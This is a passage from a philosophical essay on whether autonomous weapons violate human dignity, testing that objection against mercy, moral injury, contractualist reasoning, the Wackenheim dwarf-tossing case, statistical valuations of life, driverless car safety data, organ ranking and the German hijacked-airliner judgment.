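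People who want humans to carry the burden of killing may be trying to protect the target's chance of mercy, the moral development of the person deciding, or the public's responsibility for violence done in its name. These goods benefit different people, and an army might keep one while losing another.

### The chance that someone will not shoot

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that human agency matters in war because it includes the power to refuse an order. A soldier with his finger on the trigger can still change his mind, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected a target will fire. Leveringhaus says it can be better not to kill someone even when killing is permissible, especially since the law lets soldiers kill a man for being a combatant even if he has done nothing yet. He does not claim that enemy fighters have a right to be spared.

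The objection also applies, less strongly, to some older weapons. Leveringhaus discusses the NATO pilots who bombed targets in Kosovo from 15,000 feet, working from coordinates and never seeing the people below. They had little opportunity to feel pity, but each still had to decide to release the bombs.

A more sweeping argument, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, is that once machines have replaced soldiers entirely, neither side can reasonably believe that a non-lethal outcome remains possible. That is too strong, because some proposed machines would accept surrender or disable weapons. But such a machine would spare people by following a rule, and nobody would reconsider the rule when the machine was about to fire.

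Soldiers sometimes hold back. Saxon describes how the Confederates declined to attack the weakened Union army after defeating it at Fredericksburg in 1862. One of their officers later explained that they did not want more bloodshed. But Saxon also quotes a soldier who remembered Germans leaving their trenches with their hands up on the first day of the Somme. To him and his comrades, he said, "they had to be killed". A soldier who has the discretion to spare a man he may lawfully kill also has the opportunity to kill a man whom the law protects.

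Neither example shows how often soldiers hold back. The best-known figure comes from the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that on average only about 15 per cent of American infantrymen fired at the enemy during a battle. He said he learned this by interviewing groups of soldiers soon after they fought. The historian Roger Spiller (1988), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found no evidence that Marshall had collected the data systematically. Even an accurate count would not show whether soldiers held their fire out of mercy, out of fear or because they saw no enemy, so it could not support Leveringhaus's point by itself.

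Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, thinks mercy is the only argument from dignity that does not turn into some other kind of argument, but he gives it little weight. His example is the Union general Ulysses Grant, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge from Richmond in 1865 and could not bring himself to shell them. He hoped to capture them soon, but over the following week the men he had spared faced his soldiers again in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant knew the wider military situation and had the authority to expose his troops to extra risk, but a private who lets an enemy go has neither that knowledge nor that authority. Zając concludes that mercy shown by low-ranking soldiers in a just war probably does more harm than good on average, and that in an unjust war they should not be fighting at all.

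This is a good reply to anyone who claims a right to mercy, but Leveringhaus claims only that mercy is desirable. Zając's judgment about the average is also a guess. He himself makes exceptions for soldiers who bear little blame for fighting, such as children and people whom a regime forces to fight by threatening their families. He cites an incident in Afghanistan, described by the former US soldier Paul Scharre, in which insurgents used a child of about six as a lookout. Killing the child might have protected Scharre's small unit from attack, but the men did not consider it an option.

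Zając answers that commanders can exercise mercy in advance through the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire. A rule could forbid machines to fire on anyone below a certain height. That rule would have protected the lookout but not a tall boy of fifteen, and no rule covers every case a humane soldier would recognise. But commanders can give machines more merciful rules than they give soldiers, because machines have no lives to lose.

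In the district example, mercy saves no one, because the crews and the machines kill the same 200 fighters. If the crews spared fighters out of pity, they would have to spare more than ten to kill fewer people in total than the machines. The figure of 30 civilians killed by the crews already reflects any kindness or cruelty they would show to civilians.

### Asaro's demand for a considered decision

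Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, proposes a treaty based on the principle that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". He therefore wants more than a chance that the soldier will relent. A person's involvement satisfies the principle only if that person has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and is accountable for the result.

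Asaro argues that the law of war requires a deliberate human decision to kill, a claim Heyns adopted. Rules about who may be attacked need interpretation because no one can write them precisely enough to settle every case. In his view, producing the same answer by calculation does not meet the combatant's duty to deliberate. When a state decides about someone's human rights, he says, no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a person.

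Many soldiers would fail Asaro's test. A frightened 20-year-old with two seconds to decide has neither the time nor the information it requires. Asaro anticipates this, and argues against lowering the standard just because bad conditions can reduce people to the level of machines. He wants governments to spend their money on helping people decide better.

That is sensible advice for a government planning its research budget, but the commander has to use the crews he has. Suppose they meet Asaro's conditions in half of the killings they carry out. Then 115 of their 230 victims would die after a considered decision. The machines would kill 220 people, none of them after such a decision, but ten more civilians would live. Anyone who prefers the crews has to think that a considered decision is worth a great deal to people who die anyway.

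### What killing does to the people who do it

Riesen, who also argues that states should spare their own soldiers, sees the burden of deciding as a reason to use the machines. On the Blog of the APA, he imagines a drone strike on a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of eleven people (four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders) votes. Even if both were equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel, because a mistake would leave eleven people with a little guilt each instead of one person with all of it. He compares this to pain, arguing that it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. In his view, autonomous weapons would similarly move blame from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and governments.

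The panel example supports sharing responsibility better than it supports autonomy. All eleven panel members consider the particular house and people, so Asaro could approve of the panel and still reject the machine. Riesen also admits that sharing responsibility might make drone pilots less careful. He thinks this would not matter with autonomous weapons, because the machine's behaviour would stay the same. But the people who build and launch it might become less careful too.

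There is some evidence that killing harms those who do it. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms in Iraq war veterans* (Maguen et al., 2010) analysed health-screening answers from 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said that they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse and more anger, even after allowing for how much combat they had seen. The survey cannot prove that killing caused the symptoms, and it did not establish whether the soldiers thought they had done wrong, which is central to moral injury.

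Studies of drone crews have had mixed results. In *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* (2013), Otto and Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone pilots had higher rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and earlier problems.

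Medical records probably understate the problem, since pilots may hide symptoms that could stop them flying. Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators. They found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, but fewer than 1 per cent had that diagnosis in their records. The 4.3 per cent is still lower than the 10 to 18 per cent that the researchers cite for troops returning from deployment.

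These studies suggest that distance reduces the harm without removing it. To support Riesen, a study would also have to compare crews who choose each target with operators who launch a machine that chooses for them, and none of the three does. An operator who learns that his machine killed a child might feel less guilt than if he had fired the weapon himself, or he might feel just as much and also think that he had not been paying attention.

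Saxon accepts that the machines could spare soldiers much anguish, but thinks this is not worth the loss of responsibility. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because some of the distress is conscience at work. A soldier who shoots a child by mistake and feels nothing is not in a better moral state than one who grieves. But this does not mean the army should put soldiers in situations where they may make such mistakes.

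### Whether a society should feel the weight of its wars

On one view, a society should not be able to order killing without anyone feeling the burden of it. Saxon suggests that traumatic memories may help to prevent wars, and mentions Japanese veterans of the Second World War who credit their generation's experience with keeping Japan peaceful since 1945. If machines did all the fighting, fewer people would come home with such memories.

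According to an analysis on Lawfare, a national security law website, much depends on how responsible the people who launch autonomous weapons feel for the destruction that follows. If autonomy makes killing seem more remote, they may become less restrained. Renic and Schwarz similarly argue that these weapons dehumanise both their users and the people they kill, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral constraints.

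Human crews don't guarantee that the public feels responsible, however, and they can make it easier for everyone else to blame the soldier who fired. A state also doesn't need a soldier's considered decision before it can take responsibility. Leveringhaus recalls that after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and killed civilians, the United States paid compensation, although nobody had ordered the killings. A government could also pay compensation for people killed by its machines.

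A country can pay compensation without its citizens feeling remorse, or even noticing. If the worry is that countries will fight more wars when their citizens don't feel the weight of killing, this is again the concern that force becomes too easy to use, and the answer depends on how governments behave. If the claim is that citizens ought to feel that weight even when it prevents nothing, it is difficult to see why foreign civilians should die to make them feel it.

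### Whether ten civilians should die for it

The commander in the district cannot easily tell the civilians that ten more of them must die so that his soldiers keep the burden of deciding whom to kill. Simpson and Müller hold that an army may not increase the risk to the other side's civilians to protect its own soldiers' lives. If they are right, it can hardly increase that risk to protect its soldiers' moral development, which is usually less urgent than their survival.

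Teaching hospitals let trainees operate even though senior surgeons would probably do slightly better. They do this because future patients will need surgeons, not mainly to improve the trainees' characters, and a senior colleague stands by to limit the added risk. An army could likewise argue that its officers must practise judgment now to avoid worse mistakes later. That is a serious argument, but the army would have to show that the later benefit is worth the ten deaths and that officers could not get the practice in a less harmful way.

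Airline pilots can also lose their skill if the autopilot always flies. They can maintain it by practising in simulators and flying by hand in good weather, while still using the autopilot when it is the safer way to land in fog. An army could likewise preserve human judgment through training, planning operations, reviewing attacks, and fighting where its crews perform about as well as its machines. So it could preserve that judgment without relying on it in the district.

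Saxon could reply that this is how judgment disappears. If machines were slightly better in every battle, every commander would have a good reason to use them, and eventually no officer would know how to do without them. Governments would be right to guard against this by deciding in advance which tasks people should keep, and they could choose the tasks where keeping people would lead to the fewest additional deaths. Saxon asks for limits on transferring responsibility to machines and allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, so his argument is compatible with such a policy.

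Leveringhaus also says that saving enough lives could justify the machines, though he calls the loss of human agency a real one and sets a high bar for accepting it. Asaro disagrees, because he requires a human decision about every killing. But he bases that requirement on what the state owes to the person it kills. If the fighters in the district have such a claim, the army must answer to them for sending the machines. The officers' need to exercise their own consciences does not give the army a reason to hold the machines back in that battle.

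## Whether the people at risk would choose the machine

The commander would have to explain his choice of weapon to the district's 10,000 civilians, most of whom would probably prefer the machines. Before the attack, a civilian with no special information faces a 0.3 per cent risk of death if the crews go in and a 0.2 per cent risk if the machines do. If she only wants to live, she will choose the machines, and so will her neighbours. If all 10,000 would choose them, it is hard to see which civilian's dignity the commander offends by sending them. This argument from prior interest rests on what each person has reason to want before anybody knows who will die.

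Some civilians might care how they die as well as how likely they are to die. Simpson and Müller think many people could prefer a higher risk of death at human hands to a lower risk from a robot. They compare these people to shoppers in studies who would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes some tax. They also suggest that the prospect of robots hunting people may revive an ancient fear of predators, so that letting robots kill would seem "a kind of species disloyalty".

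On the district's figures, a civilian who considers only how likely she is to die and how she would die should prefer the crews only if death by machine is more than one and a half times as bad as death by crew. Few people would put the difference that high. But she might also live in fear of the machines, and that fear could matter more to her than a 1 in 1,000 difference in her chance of dying. Simpson and Müller expect the aversion to fade with familiarity, as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout terminals did, but the commander has to deal with the civilians as they are now. If most of them would accept the extra risk to avoid the machines, the argument from prior interest would favour the crews, though people who accept that risk for themselves have no authority to accept it for their neighbours.

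### Complaints before and after the attack

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers one explanation of why each person's interests matter in this way. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, summarises the test as asking what one could justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. The commander does not need anyone's actual agreement. The test is whether any individual has a good enough objection, and in the usual version many people's small objections do not add up to defeat one person's large one.

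Contractualists disagree about when to assess an objection. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging principles ex ante, by the prospects they give each person before anyone knows the outcome. On this approach every civilian in the district can object to the crews, because they make her death more likely than the machines would, and no civilian has an objection of that kind to the machines. Frick aims to take account of the number of deaths without aggregating, so the death toll matters only through its effect on each person's chances. If 10,000 people share the risk equally, ten fewer deaths improve each person's chance of surviving by 1 in 1,000.

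In his book Scanlon judges objections ex post, by what happens to people. Suppose the machines kill 20 civilians, all of whom the crews would have spared. Each of the 20 can object that she died because of the commander's choice. But if the commander had sent the crews, 30 other civilians would have died and could have made the same objection. Scanlon argues that when people on both sides face the same loss, an additional person on one side can break the tie, which would favour the machines.

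An opponent of the machines could reply that the losses differ because the 20 also suffer an indignity. If a contractualist compared only the heaviest individual loss on each side, even a slight indignity would then rule out the machines, however many people the crews killed, which is hard to accept. To avoid results like this, Scanlon considers, but does not quite endorse, letting numbers count when the smaller loss is nearly as serious as the greater one.

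James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sees a dilemma here. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they have trouble justifying the risks that most public policies create. If they consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from adding up costs and benefits. In the district, at least, the advice can differ. The machines mistake labourers' tools for rifles, so the labourers' risk rises from 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, while everyone else's falls from about 0.28 to about 0.09. Each labourer loses more safety (0.7 percentage points) than anyone else gains (about 0.19), so a labourer has the strongest single objection. A contractualist who refused to add up objections would have to send the crews, although ten more civilians would die, while someone who counted deaths would send the machines. The labourers object to how the machines spread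 the danger, and engineers could answer that objection by correcting the fault.

Suikkanen objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are, and proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they had to live with. On that approach, leaving aside any indignity, the 30 people the crews would kill have a somewhat stronger objection than the 20 the machines would kill, because the 30 would have faced a larger risk before they died.

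### Preferring one threat to another

Sparrow discusses an argument by Brian Williams, who wrote a book on the CIA's drone war, that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes against Al Qaeda militants to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Pilots controlled those drones remotely, but one could make the same argument for autonomous weapons. Sparrow admits that the suggestion unsettles critics, who usually claim to be defending the rights of the people living under the drones.

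Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced. He imagines civilians in an area that a foreign army has made into a battlefield, choosing between autonomous weapons and "poorly trained and/or racist heavily-armed 19-year-olds". In effect, the army has told them to accept the risk from its machines or face its soldiers. It may be rational for them to choose the machines, but Sparrow thinks their choice hardly justifies the army in sending the machines. He thinks any force the argument has comes from the deaths avoided, which makes it an argument about consequences after all.

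Williams's example doesn't fit this description exactly, because the alternative threat came from the Pakistani army, not the United States. If the United States had no influence over whether that army came, its drones were more like a dangerous rescue than a robber's demand. In the district, however, one commander controls both options.

Sparrow means his answer to apply whether or not the attacker's cause is just. A foreign power may have attacked the civilians' country without justification, or their own government may have given it good reason to fight, despite their votes and protests. The justice of the cause makes some difference, because a robber who offers a choice between handing over a wallet and handing over a watch has no right to either, while an army with a just cause may have a right to clear the district. Announcing that the army is coming is then not the same kind of threat.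 But the civilians have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and they have no say in whether the attack takes place. Moreover, if an attacker must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, the commander has no right to send the crews when the machines are ready, so "Accept the machines or I will send the crews" would be a threat to do wrong even in a just war.

Sparrow is therefore right that the civilians' preference is not valid consent, but consequences are not the only remaining reason to use the machine. Suppose a kidnapper asks his captive whether she wants the heated cellar or the freezing one. If she chooses the heated cellar, she neither consents to her captivity nor excuses it. But if he then puts her in the freezing one, he wrongs her again, and her complaint doesn't depend on anyone else's welfare. A civilian in the district can likewise complain that the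 commander exposed her to a danger he could have spared her. She can make this complaint whether or not his war is just or anyone asked her opinion.

### Whether anyone can waive dignity

A critic might say that the civilians' preference is irrelevant because dignity is not theirs to give up. This issue arose in a well-known legal dispute involving Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism. In 1991 he began appearing at "dwarf tossing" events, where discotheque customers threw him, in protective gear, a short distance onto an air bed. The mayors of Morsang-sur-Orge and Aix-en-Provence each banned one of these events, and Wackenheim challenged both bans.

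Wackenheim won at first. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), a court in Versailles held that even if the event was degrading, the mayor could not ban it without some particular local reason. A court in Marseille found no affront to dignity. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed both rulings. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor could ban the event whatever the local circumstances. The company that organised the events then stopped holding them, and Wackenheim lost his work.

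The performer whom the ban on dwarf tossing was meant to protect challenged it himself. He complained to the Committee that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer accused the Council of State of reviving an old notion of moral order to suppress something inoffensive, when French society tolerated much that was truly violent. The lawyer also asked whether mayors were to become censors of public morality and whether courts were to rule on citizens' happiness. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as emblematic of a tension between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency.

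The UN Human Rights Committee dismissed most of Manuel Wackenheim's claims against the French ban on dwarf-throwing as inadmissible. It ruled only on discrimination and found no violation. It reasoned that the ban had an objective basis because only dwarves could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. The Committee did not rule on whether a person can waive his own dignity.

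France's better argument was that putting one man's material interests first would harm the wider community he belonged to. If customers get used to throwing one dwarf for fun, other dwarfs may suffer, and Wackenheim could not consent on their behalf. This would justify the ban even if he could waive all his own claims.

On the definition used here, dignity is a standing that everyone has whatever they do or want, so no one can give it up. But consent can affect whether a particular act violates it. A surgeon can cut open a willing patient and respect her, but doing the same to an unwilling patient treats her as a thing. Some agreements may be invalid even if the person wants them, such as a contract to become a slave, which would take away any later say over her own life. A civilian who would rather face the machines does not sign away that later say.

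The Wackenheim case is also a weak precedent for refusing the machines because less was at stake. Wackenheim lost a job, which was a real loss, but refusing the machines would put civilians at greater risk of death. A hospital may reasonably stop a patient from selling tickets to his operation, but it could not reasonably refuse to perform an operation he wanted because the only safe procedure was humiliating.

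### What the fighters would choose

Wackenheim was the only person the customers threw, whereas the civilians would be choosing a weapon that also kills 200 fighters. They cannot waive the fighters' claims, just as he could not waive those of other dwarves. The machines would not make the fighters in the district safer, because the crews kill the same 200. The fighters may also prefer an enemy who can relent, though this would not improve their odds there.

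Sparrow doubts that a machine in a real battle could tell an unconscious soldier, separated from his comrades, from one lying in ambush. Even if every fighter carried a "surrender beacon" to signal that he had stopped fighting, a man too badly hurt to use it would still be in danger. But a fighter facing vengeful soldiers might be safer surrendering to a machine. Before the battle, then, it is in a fighter's interest to face whichever enemy is more likely to spare him.

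Contractualism can also support the fighters' case against the machines. Suppose the 200 are the only fighters in the district, so that each is certain to die. Ex ante, each fighter can object to an indignity that is certain, while each civilian can object only to an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is smaller than the risks some mountaineers take for pleasure. If objections cannot be added together across people, a fighter's might well be the stronger. Ex post, a civilian's objection to being killed is much stronger than a fighter's objection to the manner of death. The fighters' case is therefore strongest on the ex ante approach, which is also the approach that makes the civilians' preference for the machines look decisive.

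The commander could reply that a fighter's objection is less reasonable than a bystander's, because the fighter's conduct helps make the attack necessary. That explains why the army may kill him, but it does not show that the army may use any method it likes. Nagel's condemnation of flamethrowers suggests that some methods are still wrong. Skerker and colleagues would add that the fighter has accepted the risk of attack only from other soldiers.

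We can also ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be fighters or civilians. The crews kill 230 people in all and the machines 220, so someone in that position should prefer the crews if death by machine is more than about 4.5 per cent worse than death by crew. That threshold is far lower than the 50 per cent for a civilian thinking only of herself. We can test whether death by machine is that much worse by imagining a man who must choose between certain death at a soldier's hands and a machine that has a 96 per cent chance of killing him. Many people would choose the machine for the 4 per cent chance of living.

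A fighter already knows which group he is in, so this exercise cannot show that he would agree. He might still agree if he took up arms to protect the district, because the ten people the machines would spare are his neighbours, and he may care more about them than about who or what kills him. A fighter from elsewhere with no ties to the district may lack this reason.

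## Whether ordinary policies already trade lives by statistics

The civilians in the district are comparing a 3 in 1,000 risk of death with a 2 in 1,000 risk, and governments make similar comparisons when they limit pollution or design a road. In that sense, formulas already help determine who will probably live. Anyone who objects to a machine's deciding can therefore expect to hear either that it is too late to object, because people accepted decisions by formula long ago, or that the objection is too broad, because it would condemn traffic engineering and transplant waiting lists along with autonomous weapons.

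The complaint that the objection comes too late is weak, since an old practice can be wrong. The other answer is more serious because most critics of the weapons do not object to transplant lists, so they need to find a morally relevant difference between the two.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, makes a similar argument about other weapons in a 2018 blog post for the ICRC. If dignity rests on people's capacity to make their own choices, she says, any weapon that kills them violates it. If dignity is instead a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something lower might be an affront, but then so would being killed by a bacterium. A critic can reply that a commander sends the machine, while nobody sends the bacterium. Bernhard Koch, a moral theologian, shares some of the critics' unease, but he warns in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* that those who complain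 about reducing people to data points will hear that other military systems do the same. Many civilian policies also reduce people to data points.

### The value of a statistical life

American regulators often weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it should prevent, using the value of a statistical life. Analysts estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, then divide that amount by the reduction. If 10,000 people each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, on average one fewer of them dies, and the value of a statistical life is the $14.2 million they paid together.

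The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, a $50 million crash barrier is worth building if it is expected to prevent four deaths, which count for $56.8 million, but not if it is expected to prevent only three.

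Kant contrasted dignity with price, and here a government department has published a price. Officials can answer that they are pricing small risks, as people do themselves when they choose a job or a car, and not offering to buy anyone's life for $14.2 million. But a department that rejects the barrier still expects three more people to die than if it had built it.

Regulators who refuse to put a money value on lives still trade them against costs. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency did this because the old figures suggested more certainty than it had. Its reason had nothing to do with dignity, but a regulator who objected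 to pricing lives on principle might do the same thing. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped to develop the method, told Newsday that the change would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". That is probably too strong, because officials can weigh deaths against costs without a common unit, but an analysis that prices compliance and not deaths will tend to favour weaker rules.

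### Speed limits and estimates of civilian deaths

A government that sets a speed limit trades lives for time. Suppose a lower limit on one motorway would prevent two deaths a year and add two million hours to drivers' journeys. At $20 an hour, the lost time comes to $40 million. An analyst would value the two lives at $28.4 million and so advise leaving the limit alone. Many drivers who have never seen the calculation would agree with the result. The public shares the risk and the convenience, but unequally, since pedestrians and people without cars get more of the risk.

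Armies make a grimmer version of this calculation before planned air strikes. American officers estimate how many civilians are likely to die, using the reach of the blast, the type of building and the number of people normally inside at that hour. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander must make the decision. Software can do much of this work, which is close to what Noel Sharkey calls the easy problem of proportionality. The civilians enter the decision only as a number, but an officer who refused to estimate deaths for that reason would probably kill more of them, and few critics of autonomous weapons want armies to stop making these estimates.

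However, a person still approves the strike after seeing the estimate. Critics can accept the estimate and object only when the machine also chooses the target.

### Driverless cars

In a driverless car, the machine makes the decisions that lead to a crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

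By those figures, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones, allowing for chance in Waymo's counts but treating the human rates as exact.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and it raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Driverless taxis also often have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found from federal crash reports that 52 per cent of driverless vehicles in crashes were empty. But empty seats cannot explain why Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would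 have had 93.

Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study behind the company's method, covers 56.7 million miles. Jang reports that the largest reduction it found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. He also cites an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, that found Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than even drivers of recent models. All of this concerns one company in cities it chose, so it does not show that driverless cars in general are safer.

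If the figures are roughly right, a city that banned Waymo's driverless taxis to protect dignity would accept dozens of additional serious crashes. The people hurt in Waymo's three serious crashes might complain about a faulty sensor or a careless company, but hardly anyone would say they had suffered an indignity that people hit by human drivers do not.

A self-driving car might also have to choose whom to hit. In Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin considers cars that would steer into one person to avoid five, and notes that on some accounts this violates the right to life and human dignity. Selecting a victim makes such a car more like the weapon, although the car would avoid harming anyone if it could.

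### Testing the replies on organ ranking

Critics of the weapons have three replies to these comparisons. Organ ranking is the best test of those replies because a score determines an identified person's chance of living. In the United States, each adult waiting for a liver has a score, based mainly on blood tests, that estimates their risk of dying within three months without a transplant. When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients, largely by that score and by distance. The best kidneys go first to the patients who are predicted, by another formula, to live longest after the operation. Doctors can decline an organ for a patient or apply for extra points, but a surgeon cannot give a liver to the patient she thinks most deserving.

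Suppose one liver suits two patients in the same hospital, one with a score of 34 and the other with 31. The patient with the higher score gets it, and the other dies a week later.

One reply to the charge is that spreading a risk over many people differs from selecting a person to be killed. That distinguishes the weapons from speed limits, but the transplant list also selects individuals. Haiden similarly distinguishes algorithms that decide directly whether someone lives from those that only contribute to a death, such as a program that rejects a job applicant who then kills himself. It is hard to argue that the liver score only contributes, since everyone involved knows that the patient with a score of 31 may die.

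The transplant list differs from the weapon because it decides who gets rescued. The patient with a score of 31 dies of liver disease, and nobody attacked him. Koch makes a similar point about surgery. He thinks most people would rightly let a robot take out their appendix if it had a better record than human surgeons. But killing does nothing for the person killed, and he thinks whoever does it should at least be aware of killing a human being. He admits that this relies on an intuition and doubts that it could persuade enough people to support a treaty.

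If Koch is right, the reply applies to the people a weapon targets. It applies much less to civilians killed as a side effect, because nobody selects them and the commander spreads the risk among them much as a road planner does among road users.

A second reply is that unknown victims differ from identified ones, and governments act as if they do. A state may spend $30 million to rescue one trapped miner after declining to spend the same sum on roof supports that would have saved three. Part of the explanation may be that the trapped miner faces almost certain death while each of the others faces a small risk, and a contractualist can hold that a concentrated risk gives someone a stronger claim to help. Knowing who the victim is seems a weaker reason to spend more.

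This reply fails for the transplant list, because the patients have names and their doctors know them. It is also a problem for critics of the weapons, because the commander in the district does not know who the 200 fighters are, so they are as anonymous to him as the motorists. A fighter is identified only when the machine's sensors pick him out. If identification makes the killing worse, it should count against the crews too, since they also pick out a particular man. To object only to the machine, the critic has to add that being picked out by a machine is worse, which is the point in dispute.

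A third reply is that people adopt the formula and answer for it. In 2024, for example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the value of a statistical life for children at twice that for adults. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk. Commissioners made both choices openly, and others could criticize them. Committees likewise publish and revise the rules for the liver score, and a patient who asks why he came second can have someone go through the arithmetic with him.

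This reply explains better than either of the others why organ ranking is acceptable. But it suggests how an army might make its weapons acceptable too. Officers could approve the rule a machine uses to select targets, review each death and answer for the results. They could hardly publish the rule, because the enemy would use it to evade attack. If the rule is a neural network, nobody may be able to explain why it picked a particular man. The patients also belong to the public for whom the committees write the rules, while the fighters have no say in how the other side targets them. But the fighters have no say in the orders given to human crews either, so this difference is no reason to prefer the crews.

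### The hijacked airliner

The strongest legal evidence that dignity can take priority over the number of lives saved comes from Germany. In 2005, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a man's threat to crash a light aircraft into a Frankfurt skyscraper, parliament passed a law on hijacked planes. It let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. Six people complained that the law allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

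The court gave two grounds, only one of which involved dignity. The first was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to prevent a disaster of this kind. The second was that the law violated the right to life together with the guarantee of dignity, as far as it affected innocent people on board. The passengers and crew have already lost control of their situation to the hijackers. The court reasoned that if the state shoots them down, it too treats them as "mere objects", because it kills them as a means of saving others.

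The court then rejected several arguments against this conclusion. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". It answered the argument that they would die anyway by saying that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. It also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It held that the state must protect the people on the ground too, but only by means the constitution allows. The judges stressed how little anyone on the ground would know about events on board, but their ruling did not depend solely on that uncertainty, so better information would not have made the law constitutional.

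Lin cites the judgment to show that ranking dignity above security is not absurd, and he is right about that. The court did not consider whether the plane would kill 50 people on the ground or 5,000. Anyone who thinks no wrong can outweigh saving lives has to explain why the judges were mistaken.

The judgment gives much less support to the claim that a machine's decision is such a wrong. Under the law, only the defence minister or a deputy in the government could give the order to shoot, so a human being would have decided, and the court still found that the passengers would be treated as objects. If software better than any minister at telling a hijacking from a broken radio had given the order instead, the passengers would have had the same complaint, because the court objected to what the state would do to them, regardless of who or what made the decision.

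Lin says the law treated people as numbers and that, since numbers are all a computer can understand, society may forbid machine killing for the same reason. But the court objected to deliberately killing innocent people to save others, not to counting lives. Germany, after all, leaves long stretches of its motorways without a speed limit, though officials can estimate the additional deaths.

The fighters in the district resemble the hijackers more than the passengers. The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because making them bear the consequences of their choices treats them as responsible people. It struck down the law even for that case, but only because the law exceeded the federal government's powers. A machine that attacks people only for what they are doing might also treat them as responsible people. The parallel is imperfect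 because hijackers, as the court noted, can save themselves at any time by abandoning the attack, while a fighter facing a machine that ignores surrender cannot.

The civilians in the district are innocent, like the passengers, but if the commander holds back his machines, his own crews kill 30 civilians, whereas if the air force holds its fire, the hijackers do the killing. Nothing in the court's reasoning supports killing 30 civilians rather than 20. The court also limited its ruling to deployments outside war.

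### Which versions of the objection these policies undermine

These comparisons make several versions of the dignity objection look untenable. If treating a person as a number were enough to violate dignity, armies would have to stop estimating civilian deaths. If no algorithm may decide who lives, hospitals would have to go back to letting surgeons choose among their patients, which invites favouritism. And if death through a machine's decision were always an indignity, cities would have to keep human taxi drivers even if they injured several times as many pedestrians as driverless cars did.

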